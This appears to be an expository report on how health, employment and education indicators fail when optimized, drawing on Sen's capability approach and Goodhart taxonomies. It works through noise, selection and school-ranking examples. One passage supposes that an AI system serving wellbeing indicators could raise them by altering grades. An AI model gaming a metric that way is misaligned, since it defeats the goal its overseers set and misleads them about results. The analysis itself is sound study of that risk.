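# How health, employment and education indicators fail as targets: regressional, causal and extremal Goodhart effects

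## Functionings, capabilities and the indicators that stand for them

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives are going, and how well a society serves them, by what they are really free to do and to be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. The United Nations Development Programme, several national governments and many health economists have since drawn on it to define poverty or assess public services. But most of the statistics they use record what people have achieved: whether they are healthy, have a job or finished school. These figures are normally a fair guide to how free people are. They become a worse guide when somebody tries to push them as high as possible, because an employment rate or a school completion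 rate can rise in ways that leave people no freer, or even less free.

### What Sen and Nussbaum hold

Sen proposed judging how well off people are by the lives they are able to lead, rather than by the two established measures, resources and satisfaction. He argued that counting resources overlooks how differently people can use the same goods, since a bicycle is useless as transport to someone who cannot ride. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts his objection to relying on satisfaction, which is that people in hardship learn to expect less, so someone very sick may sincerely report good health.

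A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as being nourished, employed or literate. A *capability set*, or "real freedom", is all the combinations of functionings that a person could really achieve if she chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has every legal right to vote but cannot really do so, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. Sen usually illustrates the gap between functioning and freedom by comparing someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both may eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could choose to eat more.

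Sen and Nussbaum disagree about which functionings count. Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment, and wants every constitution to guarantee each of them up to a threshold. Sen refuses to fix a list and leaves the choice to public discussion. They also use the word "capability" differently. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, notes that Sen at first used it for the whole set of combinations of functionings a person could achieve, while Nussbaum and most later writers speak of many capabilities, one for each achievable functioning. Sen's older usage suits this report better, because problems with indicators often lie in how functionings combine.

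### One capability set on two axes

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a low-skilled single parent in a society with little public support. She could take a job with long hours and a long commute and feed her family from the wage, or she could stay at home and give her children the care they need. A list of her separate opportunities would leave out the hardest part of her situation, which is that she cannot do both.

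A graph can show a choice of this sort, with weekly hours of paid work on the horizontal axis and weekly hours with the children on the vertical axis. Each point is one way of dividing the week. A parent with 60 hours to divide can reach at most the points on or below the line from 60 hours of family time to 60 hours of work. Which of those points she can reach in practice depends on employers, childcare and money. The table gives the capability sets of three invented parents, leaving out weeks in which some hours go unused.

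| Parent | Combinations she could achieve (work, family) | Combination she achieves | Labour statistics | Her highest level on each axis, taken separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0, 60), (20, 40), (30, 30), (40, 20) | (40, 20) | employed | (40, 60) |
| Bea | (0, 60), (40, 20) | (40, 20) | employed | (40, 60) |
| Cora | (40, 20) | (40, 20) | employed | (40, 20) |

Ana, Bea and Cora each work 40 hours a week and spend 20 with their children, and a labour force survey would correctly count all three as employed. Ana's employer would let her work part-time. Bea lives where employers offer 40 hours or nothing, a possibility that Karimi, Brazier and Basarir (2016) raise in *The Capability Approach*. Cora has no savings or other income, so she has to take the full-time job. Their shared combination of work and family time is only one element of each person's capability set. Observing it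 shows that this combination was open to them, but not how many others were, if any.

### Why statistics record functionings

People never take up most of the options in their capability sets. To map Bea's set, a statistician would have to find out how local employers would have answered a request for 20 hours a week and whether she could have paid the rent on that wage, but could get her actual hours from the payroll. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, following Sen, that functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities. In *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, Alkire (2015) acknowledges that most available data are about achieved functionings.

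One remedy is to ask people what they could do, and health economists have written several questionnaires that do this. One of the most developed, ICECAP-A, covers five aspects of adult life: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each aspect, respondents pick one of four statements. The stability statements range from being able to feel settled and secure in all areas of life to being unable to feel settled and secure in any.

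Karimi and colleagues identify a fault in this method that would remain even if every respondent answered perfectly. Asking "are you able to" about each area separately records the highest level a person could reach in that area, even if reaching it would mean a lower level in the others. In their diagram, a person faces a trade-off between two functionings and can reach (2, 2), among other points. Her highest possible level is 3 in one functioning and 4 in the other, so the questionnaire places her at (3, 4), which is outside her capability set. The last column of the table has the same fault. Ana can truthfully answer that she is able to work 40 hours a week and that she is able to spend 60 with her children, but the two answers add up to 40 hours more than she has.

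When functionings do not compete, the separate answers add up to the best reachable combination, but they leave out the rest of the set. Karimi and colleagues compare someone who can reach (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 4) with someone who can reach only (1, 1) and (4, 4). Both are recorded as (4, 4). For the same reason, the questionnaire cannot distinguish Ana from Bea, though it would distinguish Cora from both, which the employment figure does not. A similar error can occur between people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, two spouses have an infant at home, and each may be free to hold a demanding job only if the other does not. If asked separately whether they could hold such a job, both may well answer yes.

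Respondents cope with such questions fairly well. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, had people think aloud as they filled in ICECAP-A and found problems of any sort on fewer than 10% of the items, although some participants struggled with the wording. Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*, gave people the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. Their answers were moderately consistent, somewhat less so than their answers about their health. These findings do not meet the objection, which concerns what a truthful answer means. How much the fault matters in practice depends on how often functionings compete, and Karimi and colleagues found little research on that. They suggest asking for the most valued combination a person could reach and adding a separate measure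 of choice, though in 2016 they had no such measure to offer.

### Why achievements usually track freedom

So in practice people who want to assess real freedom use an *indicator*, which is a measured functioning, or a statistic built from functionings, that stands in for it. This works as well as it does because most people want health, education and work, and most of those who can get these things choose to. When a district gains a clinic, or its employers stop turning women away, people have more options and the figures rise.

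*Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al-Janabi, 2017) reports a survey in which 943 people in the UK rated both what they were able to do (capability) and what they actually did (functioning) in each ICECAP area, giving 4,637 pairs of answers. The two ratings were equal in 86% of pairs. Capability was higher in 12%, nearly always by a single level. In the remaining 2%, people reported doing more than they were able to do, which is logically impossible and gives an idea of the noise in such answers. Of those who completed every item, 34% reported a gap between the two ratings in at least one area, most often achievement.

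These figures probably overstate how closely functioning matches capability. The respondents were a convenience sample of relatives of people who had had meningitis, and many reported the top level of a four-level scale. For autonomy, 75% reported the highest level of capability and 70% the highest level of functioning. Someone at the top of both scales cannot show a gap, even if she leaves many options unused. People with degrees and people in poor health reported gaps more often, so the difference between functioning and capability is partly systematic, and averaging over a large sample will not remove that part.

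According to Alkire, a statistic of functionings can be read as a measure of freedom only if most people value the functioning enough to achieve it when they can, and if the statistician allows for those who abstain by choice. The poverty index she developed with the economist James Foster does this with a cutoff. It adds up the areas in which people fall short, weighted by importance, and counts them as poor only if their total passes a threshold such as a third, so that one or two unusual choices don't make someone count as poor. Alkire concedes that the cutoff allows for a fixed amount of abstention, while the real amount varies. Robeyns reports a rule of thumb for comparing groups, which is to treat a gap in functionings as a gap in capabilities unless there is a plausible reason why one group would choose differently. The rule is easy to apply to assault, since nobody chooses to be a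 victim, but harder to apply to paid work, which people give up to study, to raise children or because they can afford to. A difference in employment rates may therefore need further evidence before it counts as a difference in freedom.

People must also have been free to refuse for a high figure to suggest wide options. If nobody is allowed to leave school, full attendance is compatible with capability sets as small as Cora's. The figure also suggests wide options only if nobody is steering it. Alkire cites a warning by the commission on measuring social progress, in which Sen took part with the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, that a high level of functioning can reflect the choices of a benevolent dictator. What people value and what they may refuse tend to change slowly, but the condition about steering can lapse on the day an official adopts the indicator as a target.

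### Goal, indicator and error

Some notation makes this easier to follow. Let V be the *goal*, the value of people's capability sets, and let U be the indicator. Whatever makes the two differ is the error, X, which may include luck, mistakes of measurement, unusual tastes and compulsion. In the simplest case

U = V + X.

Writing V as one number is a strong assumption. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed ranking sets by how many options they contain, but a count can overstate or understate the value of a change. A tenth brand of washing powder hardly matters, even though it adds an option. Sen holds that eradicating malaria makes people freer, although it adds no option, since nobody gains the choice of living with the disease. Karimi and colleagues conclude that a valuation must weigh both the number of options and their quality, and that health economists have not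 worked out how. Nussbaum denies that her ten capabilities trade off against one another. V is therefore a placeholder for whatever valuation a society could defend.

Standard welfare economics values a set of options by its best element alone, which would remove much of the difficulty. If Ana, Bea and Cora each like a 40-hour week best, this method counts them as equally well off, and the achieved point is all anyone needs to know. The capability approach instead holds that someone who can choose among several careers is better off than someone limited to one, even if both would pick the same career. If that view is wrong, the gap between U and V is smaller than Sen's followers think, but some gap remains because people do not always get or choose what is best for them.

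### Goodhart's law and the ways an indicator can fail

In 1975, in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart described a problem with monetary targets. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, officials would choose a measure of money because it was related to incomes or inflation, and that relation would soon disappear. Goodhart concluded that a pattern that holds in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the case of money, this happened because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, according to a University of Cambridge page on the history of the law. In an everyday example from a Lancaster University teaching dialogue, policy-makers try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings, but couples marry, or have children, without them.

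Goodhart's sentence covers collapses with quite different causes. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort them into four types, expanding a list that Scott Garrabrant published in 2017. They call it a *Goodhart effect* when optimizing an indicator breaks down its link to the goal. Garrabrant illustrated his list with examples from basketball, where height correlates with skill.

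In a *regressional failure*, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score, so the goal is achieved less fully than the score suggests. Height helps a basketball player, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who Garrabrant says is only 6 ft 3 in.

In a *causal failure*, an intervention raises the indicator in a way that does not advance the goal. In Garrabrant's example, someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up the sport, which does not make them taller.

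In an *extremal failure*, the optimizer pushes the indicator to values where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

*Adversarial failure* requires a second agent with its own aims, who learns which indicator the optimizer uses and acts on that knowledge. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height.

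Many policy cases in health, employment and education look adversarial, since a ministry sets a target and hospitals or teachers respond to it, but they still bear on what a single optimizer would do. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that other agents cause failures through the same mechanisms that operate when there is only one optimizer. They give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the grades without improving learning. This is a causal failure if the teacher is the optimizer, and an adversarial one if a ministry is optimizing and the teacher is responding to its target. In either case, altering grades raises the average, and a ministry acting alone, or an AI system asked to serve wellbeing indicators, could do this as well as the teacher could. Teachers have careers to protect and know their classrooms closely, so their record is good evidence that an indicator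 can be raised in this way, but much weaker evidence of how often a different optimizer would discover how to do it.

### Optimization strength, selection and intervention

How badly an indicator fails may depend on how strongly someone optimizes for it. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) discusses AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of measuring an optimizer's power by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. The simplest version counts the options searched. A ministry that keeps the job-training programme whose leavers most often find work hits the top tenth if it compares ten programmes, and the top thousandth if it compares a thousand.

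*Optimization strength* is how far an optimizer can move U from its ordinary value. Searching more options increases it, but only slowly if scores follow a normal curve. In that case, the best of ten options is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9.

Comparing programmes in this way is *selection*, choosing among existing options by their score. *Intervention* is acting on the world to change the score, as when the ministry pays each programme a bonus for every leaver in work. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, while a causal failure requires an intervention. A ministry that ranks programmes will be misled by luck, but the ranking does not change what the programmes do, at least until their managers learn of it.

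Demski draws a related distinction between selection and control. A search algorithm can try an option, see its score and discard it. A controller, such as a guided missile, follows one path and cannot go back, so any judgement of how well it did depends on paths it never took. Governments are mostly controllers. But Demski adds that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in a chess program, which examines many moves and plays one. A planner could likewise search thousands of possible employment policies and carry out the one with the highest predicted U. The planner would be selecting among predictions, some of them too high by luck, and then intervening based on the highest. It could also consider policies whose results would fall outside the range of existing cases. If no district has ever had more than nine in ten adults at work, comparing districts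 will not reveal a higher rate, but a law that obliges everyone to work might produce one.

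## Regressional failure: choosing options whose scores are partly luck

A ministry that keeps the job-training programme with the best employment score will probably keep one that is both good and lucky. A local factory may have been hiring when the trainees left, or a clerk may have recorded some one-week placements as jobs. The programme's score will usually be lower the next year, even though the programme has not changed. The size of the drop depends on how much of the spread in scores came from error.

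### The expected goal at a given score

Take U = V + X and measure all three as distances from the average programme, so that each averages zero. Suppose that V and X are independent and follow normal curves. The *reliability* of the indicator, r, is the share of its variance that comes from the goal:

r = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With normal variables, the expected goal at a given score u lies on a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Since X is independent of V, that covariance is simply Var(V), and the slope is r:

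E(V | U = u) = r × u.

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the best estimate of true performance is the score moved towards the average. If the reliability is 0.8, a programme that scores 10 points above average is probably about 8 points better than average, and luck accounts for the other 2.

Let V and X both have variance 1, so the reliability is 0.5 and scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning programme has an expected score of 2.18. The table repeats the calculation for longer lists. Its last column gives the result for a ministry that could observe V and rank programmes by it.

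| Programmes compared | Winner's expected score (U) | Winner's expected goal (V) | Winner's expected error (X) | Expected goal when ranking by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

In every row, half of the apparent gain is noise. The gap between score and goal grows from 1.09 to 3.44 as the list gets longer, so a ministry that believed the scores would be increasingly disappointed. But the chosen option's true value on the goal grows just as fast, so if searching costs nothing, the ministry should search the longest list it can find.

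If the variance of X were only a ninth as large, the reliability would be 0.9 and noise would make up a tenth of the gain. The best of ten would have an expected score of 1.62 and an expected goal of 1.46, and the best of a million would have 5.13 and 4.61. So in the normal case, the share of the gain that comes from noise depends on reliability and not on the length of the list, and it is the same for weak and strong optimization. A small agency may well face noisier scores than a large one, but only because it has less data on each programme.

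### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts also know this effect. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their example, reproduced in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This happens because an option tends to rank first when its estimate happens to be too high.

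The argument applies even when a policy has exactly the same effect every time someone tries it. When a planner ranks policies by their predicted U, X is the forecaster's error, and the top-ranked policy would still do worse than predicted.

### Noise in school rankings

American states began rating schools by their pupils' test scores in the 1990s. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger (2002) used data from North Carolina to measure how much of the variation in such scores lasts. The median American elementary school has only 69 pupils in each grade, so its average can shift because of a few gifted or disruptive children, or a disturbance on the day of the test, such as a dog barking in the car park.

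Kane and Staiger's simplest test compares each school's change in score one year with its change the next. If scores were pure noise, a lucky year would raise that year's change and lower the next year's by the same amount, so the correlation between successive changes would be −0.5. If all changes were lasting, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade mathematics, they found −0.37, which is 74% of −0.5, and concluded that about 74% of the variance in yearly changes was transitory.

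They then worked out, for three ways of rating a school, what share of the variance between schools did not persist.

| Measure (fourth-grade tests) | Smallest fifth of schools | Largest fifth of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain of the same pupils over a year | 56% | 34% |
| Change in average score from one year's class to the next | over 80% | over 60% |

North Carolina gave a banner and a banquet to the 25 schools with the largest gains. Between 1997 and 2000, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, against 1.2% of the largest tenth. Mean gains hardly differed by school size, but the variance in gains was more than four times as great among the smallest schools as among the largest. Small schools were also common among the worst performers. All but one of the elementary schools to which the state sent assistance teams were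 in the smallest 40%. In Massachusetts, the *Boston Globe* ran a long article attributing the state's most improved results to changes in teaching, but those results came from Provincetown, where 22 pupils had taken the test.

The share of variance that persists is better read as an upper bound on an indicator's reliability than as an estimate of it, because a persistent difference in scores need not come from the goal. Average scores look the most reliable of the three measures, but Kane and Staiger warn that much of their stability may come from the kinds of families each school serves. Gains are fairer to schools in poor districts, but noisier. If the goal is pupils' real freedom, other things also count as error, such as coaching on the format of the test, which could raise a school's scores every year without giving its pupils any more options.

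In the North Carolina data, gains are noisier for small schools than for large ones, whereas the normal case assumed that every option was equally noisy. Suppose that a small school's gain is 10 points above average and a large school's is 8. If persistent differences make up 44% of the variance among small schools and 66% among large ones, as in the table, the expected lasting advantage is 4.4 points for the small school and 5.3 for the large one. The small school gets the banner for its larger gain, even though the large school has the larger expected lasting advantage.

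Harder selection makes this worse. In a hypothetical set of training programmes, half have scores with a reliability of 0.5 and half 0.9, and the goal V has variance 1 in both halves. Among programmes that score 1, the expected goal is about 71% of the score. Among those that score 4, it is only about 52%, since nearly all of them come from the noisier half. The expected goal still rises, from 0.71 to 2.08, but noise here makes up a larger share of the score under stronger selection.

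### Groups picked for extreme values

Governments also select from the bottom of a ranking to decide who gets help. The low scores of the people or places they choose are partly due to bad luck, so those scores will tend to improve whether or not the help works.

Chile's 900 Schools Programme, or P-900, directed resources to schools whose average test scores fell below set cutoffs. Some of these schools had just had a bad year. If 70% of the variance in scores reflected lasting differences between schools, a group of schools 10 points below average would be expected to score only 7 points below the next time, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the programme with 3 points. Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores to Rank Schools*, found that conventional evaluation methods did overstate the effects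 of P-900 for this reason. To avoid the error, they compared schools just below a cutoff with schools just above it. Both groups started with almost the same scores and would be expected to rebound by almost the same amount, so any later difference between them was more plausibly due to the programme.

A similar rebound helped make a health care programme in Camden, New Jersey, famous. The Camden Coalition sent nurses, social workers and health workers to visit patients who were repeatedly in hospital, coordinate their care and connect them to social services. An early evaluation reported large falls in hospital use. According to *Effects of a Community-Based Care Management Model for Super-Utilizers*, this evaluation covered 36 participants, compared them only with their own past, and did not control for regression to the mean. Other cities adopted versions of the programme with federal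 money.

*Health Care Hotspotting*, published in 2020, reports a randomized trial with 800 patients. They enrolled during a hospital stay, and all had been in hospital at least once in the six months before it. Half were assigned to the programme, whose staff visited them at home 7.6 times on average, and the rest received the usual care. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the others. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 6 percentage points lower with the programme to nearly 8 points higher.

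The share of the programme's patients admitted to hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell by a similar amount in the control group, which received only the usual care. Without that group, the programme would have looked very successful. Patients had enrolled near the worst point of a bad spell, so the apparent effect also depended heavily on the baseline. Compared with the period from twelve to eighteen months before enrolment, the share admitted had risen by 29 points.

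The Chile and Camden cases are good evidence of regression to the mean in groups picked for extreme values, but weaker evidence about optimization, since nobody was searching for the highest score. Optimization comes in later, when funders choose among programmes by their before-and-after results. They will then tend to pick programmes that enrol people at the worst moment, whether or not those programmes help.

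Hospital use is also only a rough sign of health, and an even rougher one of freedom. A person may stay out of hospital because she is well or because she can't get there. The temporary part of the Camden figures reflected real illness, and it counts as error only if the goal is lasting health. Hospital use can also miss changes that matter to people. Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues (2024), in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*, matched 561 of the trial's participants to their Medicaid records, which cover publicly insured patients on low incomes. In the control group, 27% saw a doctor or other clinician outside hospital within 14 days of discharge, and the programme raised that share by 15 percentage points. Readmissions and emergency visits did not change. We can't tell from either set of records whether easier access to a doctor made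 these patients freer.

### Is regression to the mean a case of Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on the forum LessWrong responding to Garrabrant's original list, argues that regressional failure is not an example of Goodhart's law. The law is about regularities that collapse, and none collapses when someone picks basketball players by height. Height was already an imperfect guide to skill, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. Someone who could not measure the goal perfectly did not maximize it perfectly, which is unsurprising.

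For the normal case, the objection is mostly right. In the worked example, an extra point of score is worth half a point of goal at both the bottom and the top of the ranking. However, as the post concedes, the correlation between score and goal is weaker within the selected group. It is 0.71 among all programmes, about 0.38 among the top 10% and about 0.30 among the top 1%. The top programmes' scores are so close together that noise dominates the differences between them, so a ministry that has narrowed a thousand programmes to ten can learn little from their order. The correlation falls because the range of scores is narrow, which gives the ministry no reason to have picked lower-scoring programmes.

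The post's author would rather keep the name for failures beyond this irreducible error. Manheim and Garrabrant include regressional failure in their list, and it belongs there in one respect, because anyone who takes the winning score at face value will be wrong in a predictable direction. But the case of independent normal errors is not evidence that optimizing an indicator does harm, since selecting harder never lowers the goal in that case. It can when errors have a different distribution.

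### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large values are much more common than under a normal curve. The standard example is a power law, under which doubling the size of an error always divides its frequency by the same factor. Under a normal curve, each doubling divides the frequency by a much larger factor than the last.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the distribution of the error X affects an optimizer who keeps only the top fraction of options by their score U. They first assumed that X is independent of the goal V. With normal errors, they found only a very weak effect: the correlation between U and V among the selected options approaches zero extremely slowly. They also considered a goal distributed evenly between 0 and 1 with exponential errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail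 than normal ones. In that case, the expected value of V rises to a plateau as selection gets stricter, and selecting harder after that neither helps nor hurts.

With power-law errors and the same bounded goal, the expected V of the chosen option rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Because V cannot exceed 1, an option with a score of 5 must have an error of at least 4, and errors that large are almost equally common among good and bad options. The very highest scores therefore carry almost no information about V, and in the limit the optimizer does no better than picking at random.

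El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for where the decline begins. If ρ is the correlation between U and V among all options, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of them than about

√(1/ρ² − 1).

This comes to about 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Most social scientists would be delighted with an indicator that correlated at even 0.9 with what they cared about.

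The rule is very rough, though. They derived it for errors that are tiny compared with the goal, and it leaves out a factor that depends on the exact shape of the tail. It is possible to calculate the expected goal directly in their model, with a correlation of 0.9 and a power law whose density falls as the power 3.5, the value they use in their graphs:

| Options kept | Average goal among them |
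|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |

The turning point is nearer the top 10% than the top 49%, but the qualitative result stands. With an indicator that looks excellent in ordinary data, an optimizer who keeps the top thousandth of options does worse than one who keeps the top half.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the goal, V, is bounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also let V follow a power law, and found that the outcome then depended on whether the goal or the error had the heavier tail. If the goal has the heavier tail, U becomes an almost perfect guide to it among the highest scores. If the error does, selecting on U still eventually causes harm, but only when selection is much more extreme. In one of their examples, the rule of thumb would put the danger at about the top 1 in 256, but it appears at about the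 top 1 in 4 million. The bounded case seems more realistic for health, schooling and work. A training programme can do only so much for its trainees, and the best programme in a country is unlikely to be a thousand times better than the average one.

### When the error depends on the goal

So far, good and bad options have been equally prone to error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and classified the possible outcomes as the required score rises. If U stays correlated with V among the selected options and the goal approaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. The outcome is *benign* if that correlation falls to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum, as in the worked example with training programmes. It is *weak* if the goal levels off below its maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi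 and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any case in which further optimization lowers the goal. The results in the last table are strong in that earlier sense but weak in the later one, because the average goal falls back to 0.5 and not to 0.

With normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that dependence alters the numbers but leaves the outcome benign, provided that V varies more than X. If C is the covariance between goal and error, the expected goal among options that score above a high threshold is approximately the threshold multiplied by

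(Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C).

When goal and error are uncorrelated, C is zero and the multiplier is the reliability. With Var(V) at 1 and Var(X) at 0.5, the multiplier is then 0.67. If C is 0.5, it falls to 0.60, because good options also tend to get errors that raise their scores, so their scores exaggerate how good they are. If C is −0.5, it rises to 1 and the shrinkage disappears, because high-scoring options have scored well despite errors that tend to lower the scores of good options.

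The multiplier can be negative when the error varies more than the goal and is high mainly where the goal is low. Options with higher scores would then tend to do worse on the goal. But U and V would be negatively correlated among ordinary options as well as extreme ones, so anyone who checked the indicator before adopting it could detect the problem. This makes the case less dangerous than those in which ordinary data look reassuring.

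Heavy tails can produce such cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example in which the goal, V, is never below zero and the options with the lowest V are the most likely to have enormous errors. As the required score rises, the expected value of V falls towards zero, its worst possible value, so the outcome is strong in the full sense. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a worse example, in which V has no lower limit. The error has the same variance and a mean of zero at every level of V. Only the thickness of its tail differs, and the tail is thickest where V is lowest. The expected value of V then falls without limit as the required score rises.

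In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal collapses faster when the tail of the error is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. So one has to know which options are in the tail as well as how heavy it is. For an indicator of real freedom, the worry is that officials may be able to inflate the figures most easily in the districts where they have the most power over people.

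### What could give a social indicator heavy-tailed error

Ordinary luck probably doesn't produce power-law errors in an employment rate. If a programme has 5,000 leavers and whether each finds work is largely independent of the others, the luck in its employment rate will closely follow a normal curve. An employment rate also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far any error can raise it. A power law is more plausible for indicators with no upper limit, such as growth rates or spending per patient, particularly when a few sites have very small denominators.

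Errors that affect a whole site at once do not average out in this way. A clerk may miscode an entire column, or a manager may invent the returns. Kane and Staiger cite a study by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who estimated that cheating affected 4–5% of classroom test scores in Chicago. They looked for suspicious patterns of shared answers and sudden rises and falls in scores. In 1999 New York City wrongly sent 9,000 pupils to summer school because a test publisher had failed to adjust properly for a new set of questions. A mistake that moves every school's score together would not change the ranking of schools within the city, but it could badly distort a comparison between cities.

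Such errors can do the same damage without following a power law. Suppose the true quality of programmes is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 1% of them, good and bad alike, have records inflated enough to outrank all the others. The rest have perfectly accurate scores. Average quality is then 0.91 among the top 10% of programmes, 0.75 among the top 2% and 0.50 among the top 1%. A ministry that chose one programme in ten would hardly notice the problem, but one that chose only the top scorer out of a thousand would almost certainly pick a programme with an inflated record.

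We do not know how often social indicators behave like this. Kane and Staiger measured the variance of the noise in school scores, but that does not show how frequent the most extreme errors are. An estimate of how many classrooms cheat does not show how much the worst of them inflate their scores, or whether their pupils are learning less than others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how to infer the tail of X from a sample, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Studying rare errors requires large samples, since a sample of 500 audited sites will probably contain none of the one-in-10,000 cases that a strong optimizer would pick out. Real freedom is also difficult to study because nobody records V. An auditor can discover that a trainee never had the job listed in her file, but cannot learn from that file which other jobs she could have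 taken.

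## Causal failure: raising the indicator without widening anyone's options

A ministry that only ranks training programmes takes their errors as it finds them. Once it acts to raise the scores, it can create errors too. If U = V + X, any rise in the indicator is a rise in the goal plus a rise in the error:

ΔU = ΔV + ΔX.

In a causal failure, the intervention raises the indicator mainly or wholly through ΔX. The gain can last as long as the intervention does, unlike a high score that a programme got by luck.

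### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failures by where the optimizer acts. It may act on a *shared cause* of the indicator and the goal. Strong local demand for labour, for example, puts more people in work and gives them a wider choice of jobs, so a district's employment rate (U) normally tracks the value of its residents' capability sets (V). Suppose that each equals local demand plus an independent error with a quarter of the variance of demand. The correlation between them is then 0.8. A ministry now attracts employers until demand is equally high in every district. Both U and V rise, but the correlation between them falls to zero, because the remaining differences in employment rates have other causes, such as the number of students. If the ministry goes on sending money to the districts with the lowest rates, it will be choosing them on differences unrelated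 to their residents' options.

The optimizer may instead act on *a step between the goal and the indicator*. Families who can afford good food and can get to a shop that sells it feed their children better, so fewer of the children are underweight. The share of children at a healthy weight is therefore a fair sign of how free families are to feed them well. A school that hands out high-energy biscuits for a month before the annual weighing raises that share by changing what children eat, without changing what any family can buy. The children may well benefit, but the more the school decides what they eat, the less officials can learn about families' options from the children's weight.

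The optimizer may also *set the indicator directly*. A census office could count everyone who completed third grade as literate. The literacy rate would rise immediately without any improvement in people's ability to read.

### What a correlation leaves out

A high correlation between U and V beforehand does not protect against causal failure. Suppose both are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At least four causal arrangements could produce exactly these data.

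| How U and V are connected | Expected V of a case chosen because its U is 1 higher | Change in V if someone raises U directly by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| U causes V | 0.9 higher | +0.9 |
| V causes U | 0.9 higher | 0 |
| A shared cause raises both | 0.9 higher | 0 |
| A shared cause raises both, but U itself lowers V | 0.9 higher | −0.2 |

The −0.2 in the last row is an assumption, but it is possible because a strong enough shared cause can hide a harmful direct effect. The middle column is the same in every row, so someone who only chooses among existing cases does not need to know which row is true, but someone who intervenes does. More data on U and V will not identify the true row, since all four arrangements generate the same distribution. Even with a correlation of 0.99, both zeros in the last column would stay zero. Finding the true row requires raising U, or finding a case where something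 else has raised it, and then measuring V in a way that the intervention has not affected.

### Exam prizes in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in western Kenya. The charity had picked the schools at random from 100 that the government considered most in need of help. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared them with the other 50. The prizes ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21% to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary. Nearly half the schools won something each year.

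A school's score was the average mark of its pupils in grades 4 to 8 on the district exams. The charity foresaw that teachers might encourage weak pupils to stay away or drop out, so it gave absentees very low marks: 15 out of 100 on the multiple-choice papers, where guessing would earn about 25, and zero in English. It also counted only pupils enrolled at the start, so schools had no reason to recruit better ones.

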